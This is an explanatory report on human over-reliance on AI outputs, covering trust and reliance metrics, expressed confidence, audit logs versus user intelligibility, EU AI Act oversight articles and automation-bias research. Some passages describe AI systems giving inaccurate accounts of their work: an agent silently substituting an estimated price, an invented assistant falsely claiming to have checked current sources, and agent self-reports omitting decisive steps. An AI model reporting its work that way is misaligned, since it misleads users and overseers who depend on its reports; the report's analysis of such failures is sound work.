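# Over-reliance on confident AI outputs, and the difference between traceability and intelligibility

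## Trust, reliance and confidence: the basic terms

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Engineers and psychologists studied the same failure in people using autopilots and ship navigation systems long before language models existed. Language models have made it an everyday problem, because they answer almost any question in fluent prose and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. A common remedy is to record everything the system did, so that someone can work out afterwards where an error came from. This record may or may not help the user notice the error in time.

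Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a small case of this kind. Twelve employees of a large technology firm tried out Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser for its user. One task was to find out how much a family with two adults and two small children would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. In six of the twelve completed runs the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and went on to a final answer. The interface listed the plan, described each action in text and kept screenshots taken at regular intervals. Three of the six users did not notice the estimate at all. (The three who did notice never got to the right figure either.)

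Two terms help explain why the record beside the answer did not help those three people. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what a system did, with which inputs, versions and steps. Intelligibility is the degree to which a given user can interpret a system's behaviour, predict it and tell when it is likely to fail. The aquarium users had a great deal of traceability and, on this evidence, not much intelligibility. Explaining why they accepted the answer requires more work on definitions, because people who write about the subject use "trust" and "confidence" to mean several different things.

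### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, collected definitions of trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the resulting state of being at risk. They organised these using an older framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (human or machine) will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and in Lee and See's diagram of well-matched trust it is another label for what the automation can do.

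Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted their navigation system. They did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which lost them some of the automation's benefit.

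Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on an answer they doubt. One of the aquarium participants saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The participant was describing reliance as trust.

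In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) present a model in which trust is only one of the attitudes that lead to behaviour. They also distinguish the cues a system gives about its trustworthiness from how the user interprets them. This distinction matters for language models because they can easily produce a confident tone, which is one such cue.

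"Operational trust" is mainly a practitioners' phrase, and its meaning varies. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), it refers to one of four ways practitioners establish that a system deserves trust, which is to keep measuring outcomes and feed the results back. One interviewee, who runs crew-planning systems, found AI most valuable in real-time recovery, where feedback arrives in seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. *Trustworthy AI series, part two*, by the British company Smith Institute (2026), uses the phrase for something closer to control-room work, where operators can question, challenge and override an output. This report uses it to mean trust as shown by whether people accept, check, correct or override a system's outputs at work. The label is awkward because Lee and See's definitions would place this nearer to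 reliance than to trust, but behaviour is the part that a workplace can observe.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), using wording from earlier experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepted, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejected. Appropriate reliance is the share of all answers that were either right and accepted or wrong and rejected.

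In an invented example, an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%, and over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. A manager who saw only that the user agreed with the AI on 90 of the 100 answers would have little reason to worry. Appropriate reliance, which counts the 76 right answers accepted and the 6 wrong ones rejected, is 82%. A user who accepted every answer unread would score 80%.

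Agreement does not reveal the problem because very different users can have the same level of agreement. In the table below, Ana is the user just described, and the other two users are given the same 100 answers.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 50% |
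| Carla | 70 | 20 | 90% | 12.5% | 100% |

If users agree with a system 90% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, we can conclude only that over-reliance is between 50% and 100%. In most workplaces, nobody even knows the system's accuracy on the job at hand.

Better systems make this harder to see. Write p for the share of answers that are right, U for the under-reliance rate and O for the over-reliance rate. Then

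agreement = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)O.

For Ana, this is 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90. If the system improves until it is right 98% of the time and Ana behaves exactly as before, agreement rises to 94.5%, of which her accepted errors make up only 1.4 points. She does less damage because there are fewer errors to accept, but she still accepts 70% of the wrong answers that reach her. Her employer would have to check about 500 answers to find ten wrong ones.

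A trust questionnaire misses the problem for a different reason, which is that it measures average trust across the whole system. Suppose Ana says that the system is right about four times in five, and she is exactly correct. Her trust matches the system's overall capability, but it lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Applied to single answers, this means that her trust should fall when an answer is bad, and it barely does.

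*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyzes 122 low-confidence test items that the experimenters passed to people. With one form of AI assistance, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right, which makes the under-reliance rate 23%. They adopted it 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, which is the over-reliance rate. Participants did distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, but the difference in adoption was only 16 percentage points, and the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 items.

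### Whose confidence?

"Confidence" can refer to the model, to its words or to the person reading them. Model confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right, which researchers measure from its internals or by asking it for a number. Expressed confidence is how certain an output appears from its wording, tone or label. Perceived confidence is how certain the user takes the answer to be. If a model assigns a ticket price a 60% chance of being right but states the price without any sign of doubt, a reader may well treat it as almost certain.

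*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) covers all three senses of confidence in an experiment on medical questions. On model confidence, the paper cautions that the probability of generating a particular output may not be what users mean by uncertainty. Users want to know how likely the answer is to be true, and a model can spread its probability over several phrasings of one true answer. To vary expressed confidence, the researchers added hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" to some of the answers. To measure users' confidence, they asked participants to rate their confidence in the AI's answer and, separately, in their own.

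They also added hedges at random to right and wrong answers alike, so that any change in behaviour had to come from the words. In a deployed system, expressed confidence should instead follow the model's confidence, which should match its accuracy (a match that researchers call calibration).

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that people take plain statements without any marker of doubt as confident assertions. This becomes more serious when one person passes an AI's answer on to another. In September 2025, an intelligence manager at West Midlands Police in England used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to look up when the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK. The result included a match against West Ham United that never took place.

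Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, dated the steps that followed in a letter to Parliament. The result was emailed the same day to the commander planning the operation, then went into the operational plan, a briefing on 17 September and a document for the city's safety advisory group dated 23 October. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, quotes the sentence from that document, which gives an opponent, a competition and an exact date, with no hedge. The advisory group therefore could not see any doubt that the model's internals or Copilot's wording may have contained. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received, including the AI's inventions.

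Layout, like wording, can convey confidence. In a follow-up study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. One participant preferred the version that showed what the agent had failed to find, and complained that the other two suggested "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

### Two ways to set up an experiment

Most experiments on reliance use a design from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" gets a recommendation from an "advisor" and then decides. The experiments differ in when the judge gets the advice.

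In the simpler version, participants see the question and the AI's answer together, then give their own answer. This resembles ordinary use, and it works for questions that people could not answer alone. The experimenter knows which AI answers are wrong, so can count separately how often participants accept right and wrong ones. Kim and colleagues used this version with 404 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions. For participants who saw AI answers, the researchers made half of those answers wrong. This produces far more AI errors to study than a good system would make, but it also makes the AI an unusually bad advisor.

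Agreement is only indirect evidence of reliance in this design. A participant who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it alone, and on a yes-or-no question random guesses will match the AI's answer half the time. Experimenters address this by comparing groups. Kim and colleagues included one group that saw no AI answers. If, say, 40% of people get a question wrong unaided and 65% get it wrong after seeing a wrong AI answer, the effect of the advice is the difference of 25 percentage points. This comparison shows the effect on the group, but not which individuals the advice misled.

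In the other version the participant answers first, then sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. Now the experimenter can watch each person move. One measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Another, for numerical estimates, is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

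A participant who first guesses 200, sees the AI's estimate of 300 and settles on 270 has a weight of advice of 0.7. Zero means the advice had no effect, and one means the participant adopted it outright.

Ana's results show why the extra answer is useful. Suppose she would have made the same mistake by herself on 5 of the AI's 20 wrong answers. Then the AI changed her mind in only 9 of her 14 acceptances. She initially disagreed with 15 wrong answers and switched to the AI's answer on 9 of them, a switch fraction of 60%. This is a better measure of how the AI affected her judgement, though 70% is still the right figure for counting the errors that got past her.

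This design also has drawbacks. People have to think about the question before they see any advice, which is often not how they work with a chatbot, and the design is of little use when they have no idea of the answer. Kim and colleagues did not use it because they did not expect participants to know the answers to the study's medical questions.

Both designs assume one question, one recommendation and one decision, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a conversation with a language model often lacks this structure. The user may rephrase, keep one paragraph and drop another, or accept the framing but dispute the facts. Even in the aquarium task, a user could carefully check the adult price and the arithmetic and still accept the one number the agent had made up. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance by results instead, as relying on the model and failing to get the desired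 outcome. This works well enough for the aquarium passes, where the desired outcome is a correct figure. It works less well in medicine, where a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis or die despite a correct one.

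## Traceability and intelligibility: what each one provides

Nobody can count the wrong answers that users accept without first finding out which answers were wrong. A record of what the system did helps with that afterwards, but a user who has to decide now needs something else. Take an invented case. On Monday 9 March 2026 an applicant asks a university's AI assistant when applications close, and the assistant answers that they close on Friday at 5 p.m. The real deadline is noon on Wednesday. The assistant's action log, which is the automatic record of the steps it executed, looks like this:

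| Time | Step | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Question received | Closing date for applications |
| 09:14:02 | Configuration | Model 4.1, instructions v17, document index of 2 March 2026 |
| 09:14:03 | Search | "application deadline" |
| 09:14:03 | Document retrieved | notice_0412.pdf, published 10 February 2025, match score 0.91 |
| 09:14:05 | Answer sent | Friday, 5 p.m. |

The assistant retrieved last year's notice, which gave the deadline as the second Friday in March. The university posted this year's notice on 4 March, two days after the last index update. An engineer who knows the system would find the problem in a minute or two, but the applicant sees only the answer. Even if they opened the log, to spot the problem they would have to know that the publication date matters more than the match score and that a newer notice should exist.

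### What a record has to hold

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats traceability as covering the decisions people made about a system as well as its components and settings. It proposes a chronological, tamper-evident record of the system's whole life, from the training data to monitoring after release.

In one of their invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends a product that the bank's own underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. Investigators need to know which model version was live in that channel, which standing instructions and text-generation settings were active, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They also need to know who approved the release and on what conditions. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers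 and email threads.

Ojewale and colleagues also say that search indexes and the definitions of the tools a model can call need version numbers. A usable record therefore holds the input, the model version and its instructions, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the approvals. The deadline log lacks only the approvals. An engineer could still reproduce the answer from it, but an auditor would also want to know who allowed the assistant to answer questions about deadlines, and which test results they had seen.

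A log usually covers one system, but errors often spread across several. Singh, Cobbe and Norval call the wider record "decision provenance". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises it as tracing a decision's inputs, nature and later effects across technical and organisational boundaries. In the deadline case, this means tracing the old notice from the admissions office to the index of the company that runs the assistant, and the wrong date from the applicant to any friends they told. Inspecting the model would reveal none of this. The claim about a football match that never took place spread in much the same way, from Copilot to an email and then to a police operational plan.

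According to Shi and DiFranzo's *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that records must connect how people built and operated a system to the purposes of governing it. Even a very large log can fail to do this. If the university has to decide whether the assistant should keep answering questions about deadlines, ten thousand match scores will not help unless they are linked to the answers that turned out wrong.

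The technical entries can also be less reliable than they look. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI systems. Azarang found none that by default records a fingerprint of everything that determines an AI system's behaviour: the model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings. (A fingerprint is a code computed from the content, so any change to the content changes the code.) Of the 27 platforms that serve models or agents, 16 record a version number by default, but people can change what a version number points to.

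Suppose the university's staff learn about the wrong date and save the new notice over the old file. An investigator who opens notice_0412.pdf in April will find the correct deadline and may conclude that the model misread the document. Azarang accepts that some systems do not need the full fingerprint. If the model, instructions and tools are fixed in the source code and the system retrieves nothing while running, a fingerprint of the code is enough.

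### What a user has to be able to predict

Intelligibility depends on what a person understands, so it cannot be determined from the contents of a file. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) set two tests for it. It should be clear which factors caused the system's action, so that users can predict how the system would have behaved in a different situation. Users should also be able to control the system by interacting with it.

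Weld and Bansal prefer this criterion to an older one called simulatability, which a model meets if a person can easily work out its output for a given input. Someone who can do that can also predict the effect of a change to the input, but the reverse isn't always true, so predicting changes is the easier test to pass.

Their main example is a kind of statistical model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

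y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

In a model of the risk that a pneumonia patient will die, y is the log odds of death (a rescaled probability) and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a curve that anyone can plot for a single feature, such as age or asthma. If only one feature changes, from a to b, the prediction changes by f(b) − f(a), which a doctor can read off that feature's graph. The model that Weld and Bansal discuss also has terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which need their own graphs.

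Caruana and colleagues found that in this model, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, which makes no medical sense. The likely reason was that asthma patients with pneumonia get fast and aggressive treatment, so fewer of them die. A doctor who sees the curve can predict that the model will underestimate the risk for an asthma patient who has not had this treatment, and can correct the error by setting the asthma term to zero. Traceability would not have caught the error, because the model had learned a real pattern from its data and a complete log of its training could have looked normal.

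Language models have no such graphs. For systems this complex, Weld and Bansal describe building a simpler model and explaining that instead. They acknowledge that the explanation then differs from how the real system works, and that users cannot easily tell whether it omits something important.

The related terms "interpretability" and "explainability" roughly follow this division. A model is interpretable if people can read its workings directly, as with the asthma curve. It is explainable if a person or another program can give a useful account of workings that people cannot read. Usage varies, and *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) uses "intelligible" to cover both. Interpretability and explainability can be seen as means to intelligibility. An explanation makes a system more intelligible to a reader only if it helps that reader predict what the system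 will do.

Zhou and Danks argue that what people need to understand about an AI system depends on their goals. Engineers want to change the system, so they need to know the causal process inside it. Users want to get something done with it, so they need to know what it does and when it does it well. People affected by its decisions can at most change what goes into it, so they need to know which inputs made a difference. One person may belong to several of these groups.

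An engineer working on the deadline assistant needs to know why its index lacked the new notice. The applicant needs to know that the assistant repeats posted notices, so its answers are wrong when those notices are out of date. An applicant later rejected for applying late may also want to know whether including the year in the question would have changed the answer.

An affected person may need to know very little about the process. Zhou and Danks give the function f(x, y) = x² − y² as an example. A computer can square both numbers and subtract, or multiply x + y by x − y. The two methods would produce different logs, but anyone who knows the formula can predict every answer without knowing which method the computer used.

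Users need more than this, because they have to decide when to rely on the system. Zhou and Danks point out that someone who knows only that a system is usually right cannot tell whether a new case falls within its normal range. Ana had this problem. She knew that her system was right four times in five and still accepted most of its errors. Zhou and Danks think developers can supply this knowledge fairly easily from design documents, which should state a system's intended functions and contexts. That seems optimistic for a general-purpose language model. Its developers did not design it for one fixed set of tasks, and they often learn where it fails from the people who use it.

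### A true account and a false one

The applicant could act on this account of the deadline answer: "This date comes from last year's notice. The assistant found no notice for this year. Confirm the date with the admissions office." The account omits most of the log, but it passes both of Weld and Bansal's tests for this answer. The applicant can predict that a newer notice might give a different date, and can respond by asking the office or by finding the new notice and giving it to the assistant.

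A language model could just as easily write, "I checked the current admissions calendar and this year's notice, and both confirm that applications close on Friday." This account reads well and answers the applicant's likely worry that the information is outdated, but it is false. The log shows only one search and one retrieved document, which was 13 months old.

Zhou and Danks distinguish between whether a system gives people the understanding they need for their goals and whether people believe it does. The distinction matters for the false account because an applicant who reads it may well feel better informed than one who got only the answer. Weld and Bansal cite a finding by the psychologist Koehler that simply presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

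The true account also goes slightly beyond the log. The log shows that the assistant retrieved the old notice before it answered, but not that the date came from the notice, since the model could have learned it in training. An engineer could test this by removing the notice and asking again. Reasoning text, the steps a model writes out before answering, may not settle this because it may not match the process that produced the answer.

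The table shows what happens depending on whether the university keeps the log and whether the applicant gets the true account.

| Arrangement | The applicant on Monday | The university in April |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable and intelligible: log kept, true account shown | Has a reason to check the date, and time to do so | Can find the old notice and fix the index |
| Traceable, not intelligible: log kept, bare answer or false account shown | Has no reason to doubt Friday | Can find the old notice and fix the index |
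| Intelligible, not traceable: true account shown, nothing stored | Has a reason to check the date, and time to do so | Cannot establish what the assistant retrieved or displayed |
| Neither: bare answer or false account shown, nothing stored | Has no reason to doubt Friday | Cannot tell a wrong answer from one the applicant misremembered |

A printed bus timetable marked "valid until December" provides intelligibility without traceability. A passenger in January knows to doubt the times, even if nobody can reconstruct how the bus company compiled them.

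One way to keep an account accurate is to fill it in from the log, so that the publication date on the applicant's screen is the date the search returned. Shi and DiFranzo similarly recommend that developers, auditors and affected people have different views of the same agent event, all tied to one identifier, so that a later explanation cannot depart from what happened. This guards against invented sources but does not guarantee that the account includes the detail the user needs. A true account that gave only the file name and the match score would not have helped the applicant.

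### Logs, interpretation and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers logs and understanding in separate articles, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, education and credit. An assistant that only answers questions about deadlines would probably not be high-risk, but one that screened applications probably would be.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and connects this to "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. It gives three uses for the logs. They should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and support monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The listed uses do not include helping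 the person viewing an output to judge it.

The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, comes closer to intelligibility. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that state the system's expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, evidently because deployers may need help to understand them.

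Article 14 covers human oversight and is the only one of these three articles that names over-reliance. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the article calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of writing this psychological term into the law.

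Requiring awareness is modest, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still accept the next wrong answer. A provider could also argue that a warning in the training materials satisfies this part of the article. The duty to enable correct interpretation is more demanding, but it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Articles 13 and 14 also concern deployers and overseers rather than everyone who receives an output. If the university bought a high-risk system, these duties would help its admissions staff understand the system, but would not entitle the applicant to an account of a particular answer.

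None of the three articles applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the longer delay is that the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were late.

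Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### What system logs leave out

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log can satisfy a plain reading of Article 12 and still contain almost nothing about the people involved. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures have other causes, such as confusion over who was responsible for a decision or a misunderstanding that nobody corrected. It proposes that logs should also record when authority passes between person and system, when someone exercises oversight, how misunderstandings get corrected, and who owns the final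 decision.

The paper applies its scheme to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice about fares from its website's chatbot. These examples illustrate the scheme but do not test whether the extra entries would prevent errors. The gap is still easy to see in the deadline log, which ends with the answer sent at 09:14:05. The log does not record whether the applicant opened the notice, asked a second question or telephoned the office, so it could not show whether they had checked the answer.

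Article 12 does require some information about people, since the logs of biometric systems must identify whoever verified a match. But a name is weak evidence of verification, because it does not show what the person looked at or whether they would have noticed a false match.

Some proposals for audit trails go further. In another invented case from Ojewale and colleagues, an AI system drafts notes for doctors, and a hospital finds that patients with abnormal test results are getting their follow-up late. The investigators' list includes how often doctors accepted the drafts with minimal edits. This rate measures operational trust, and it could help the hospital identify over-reliance if someone also checked which drafts were wrong.

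Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on AI agents, including papers and technical documents, and recorded which functions each one clearly described. Of these, 37 clearly described logs or similar traces of the agent's actions. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 4 an independent check of the result, 2 a way to undo or repair the effects, and 1 a way for someone to challenge the action.

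The numbers warrant some caution because one person did the main coding, the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, and a company may have controls it does not describe publicly. The coding was also strict. Another 40 sources partly described checkpoints, for example by mentioning human review without making clear when it happens.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces serve debugging first and answerability second. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised sending it to that recipient or who can retract it. A booking log may record a ticket purchase even though the traveller never saw the final fare. A coding agent's trace can preserve every edit for a reviewer to inspect before the change goes live, but that review comes too late if one of the agent's commands has already exposed a password. An agent's self-report, its summary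 of its own finished work, can leave out the decisive step.

Detailed logs can expose private messages, passwords and employees' working habits to people who don't need to see them. Shi and DiFranzo therefore call for limits on who can see the logs and how long organisations keep them. These limits are most important for the proposal to log more of what people do, since a record of how carefully each employee checks the AI's work is also a form of surveillance.

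### Reasons to merge the two ideas, or to settle for trust

Not everyone separates traceability from intelligibility, and many writers treat traceability as part of transparency. *From Principles to Practice* (2024), a survey of AI ethics and regulation, describes traceability as important for maintaining transparency and accountability. Ojewale and colleagues present audit trails as a form of "process transparency". There is nothing wrong with this classification, but it creates a practical risk that an organisation required to show its system is "transparent" will provide only its logs.

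*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* defines traceability and comprehensibility separately but combines them into a single dimension in its scheme for assessing organisations. Traceability concerns whether people can reconstruct and understand a system's decisions, and comprehensibility concerns whether anyone still understands the system as a whole as AI-generated parts accumulate. The paper combines them because both draw on the same organisational skill of knowing what the system does and being able to explain it.

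This argument is reasonable for a software team. One of the study's interviewees described the risk of losing track of a system's overall structure, which makes it harder to debug. Another described generated code that appears to work but that nobody can validate or maintain. Such a team is likely to struggle to trace a fault and to predict the next one. The argument is weaker for an individual user, who may have no access to the team or its logs. In the deadline case, the applicant had neither kind of knowledge, though the university's engineers could have had both.

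A different objection is that intelligibility is often out of reach, so people will have to trust AI systems anyway. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, support this with a mathematical model. An explainer knows N concepts, of which K are also familiar to the listener, and wants to explain one that is not. The explainer does not know which concepts the two share, so tries them one at a time until one connects. In the simplest version of the model, where every concept links to every other, the expected number of attempts is

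N / (K + 1).

If 19 out of 100 concepts are shared, an explanation takes 5 attempts on average, and if only 4 are shared, it takes 20. Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two sides have less in common than they had hoped, so it can be rational to give up before finding a connection that exists. This holds even though the paper's model assumes that both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor wants to understand a diagnostic model during a consultation. Comparing the diagnostic model to a set of second opinions might work, but the engineer explaining it may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

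The argument is convincing for explanations of how a model works inside, but intelligibility for a user often requires much less. The applicant already knows what a notice is and why last year's might be wrong, so one sentence is enough if the system can detect the problem and display it. The doctor's case is harder because there may be no short warning that distinguishes a bad diagnosis from a good one.

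Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for understanding, since people who accept a claim they don't understand cannot easily adapt it or pass it on. They also warn that people can come to trust language models because of plausible but false explanations, and may then demand fewer real ones.

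## Theories of why people accept answers without checking

The applicant who received last year's deadline could have checked it in a few minutes by phoning the admissions office. Psychologists explain such failures to check in several ways. People pay less attention to machines that usually work, and smooth or confident wording can make an answer seem more accurate than it is. A more forgiving explanation is that checking takes time and often isn't worth it. Employers will train staff to be more alert if they blame inattention, or try to make checks quicker if they blame the time checking takes.

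### Automation bias and complacency

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance "misuse" of automation and linked it to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Researchers call it complacency when an operator monitors a system too little because it usually works, and they use "automation bias" for the effect on decisions. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace one standard definition of automation bias to a study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998). The definition covers errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

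These errors take two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. A lawyer who overlooks a penalty clause because an AI summary left it out makes an error of omission. The same lawyer would make an error of commission by citing a case that the model invented.

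*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

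The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did. Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68).

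Exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain these results, because students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Commission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66). They were less common among students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong (−0.44), although the report's text describes the opposite relationship. Either way, the relationship may not be causal, because students who watch the gauges closely will catch more of the aid's mistakes and so give higher estimates.

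Operators learn to check a system less often as it becomes more reliable, because looking at the gauges takes attention from the joystick and operators usually find nothing wrong when they look. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates an operator with a network of simple units. The simulation reproduces this decline in monitoring and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator, which is one known way to prevent complacency.

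In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one, and practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias affected experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. But Jovchevski and colleagues point to a later review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace. Divided attention therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and a person reading a single chatbot answer may have no other task.

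If inattention causes commission errors, people should make them only when they haven't taken in the contrary evidence. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine flying a plane with engine trouble. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices and was told the reliability of both sources every time. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

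Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they check and then discount what they find. This is plausible, though the scenarios gave a percentage for each source, which made the sources unusually easy to compare. Some of the errors may instead come from a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, computer or gauges, and in the flight simulator, the aid's wrong instructions always called for some action. If this explanation is right, people should be better at resisting an aid that wrongly tells them to do nothing.

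Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and still follow the machine. In one of their examples of automation bias, crews of American Patriot missile systems in the 2003 Iraq War acted on the system's threat classifications although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Inattention is a poor explanation for a case like this, and Jovchevski and colleagues attribute strong bias to excessive trust in the machine's authority. If they are right, people who think more highly of computers should make more commission errors. According to their summary of Skitka's work, this relationship was clear when the contrary information was easy to reach but weak when finding it took effort.

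### Fluency, confidence and tone

Other theories explain acceptance by features of the answer itself. One such feature is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. True and familiar statements tend to be easy to take in, so people may come to treat ease as a sign of truth. That sign is unreliable with language models, which can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

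*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of the psychology of AI use, gives the example of a manager who writes emails in Hebrew, has a language model translate them into Thai and sends them unchecked. The review suggests that fluent output makes checking feel almost unnecessary. But the manager apparently can't judge the Thai, so convenience seems a better explanation than fluency. A proper test would give readers the same false answer in smooth and clumsy wording. The fluency theory predicts that more readers will accept the smooth version, and that the difference will shrink if they learn that the text is easy to read because of something irrelevant, such as larger type.

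People who use the confidence heuristic judge competence by confidence. This is often sensible when judging other people, because someone who is repeatedly sure and wrong gets a reputation for it. A language model's wording, by contrast, comes partly from training on human ratings, and according to *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, raters tend to prefer agreeable, fluent and confident answers.

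The confidence heuristic predicts that firmer wording will increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, especially among readers who cannot judge the content. It also predicts that the effect will fade once readers learn from feedback that the wording doesn't indicate accuracy. Experimenters can vary confidence without changing fluency, since "Friday, I think" is as easy to read as "Friday". Colombatto and Fleming have studied experimentally how much confidence people attribute to an AI.

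People may also interpret an AI's tone as they would a human speaker's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people in conversation draw inferences from what the other person leaves out, which would explain why they take an unhedged answer as confident.

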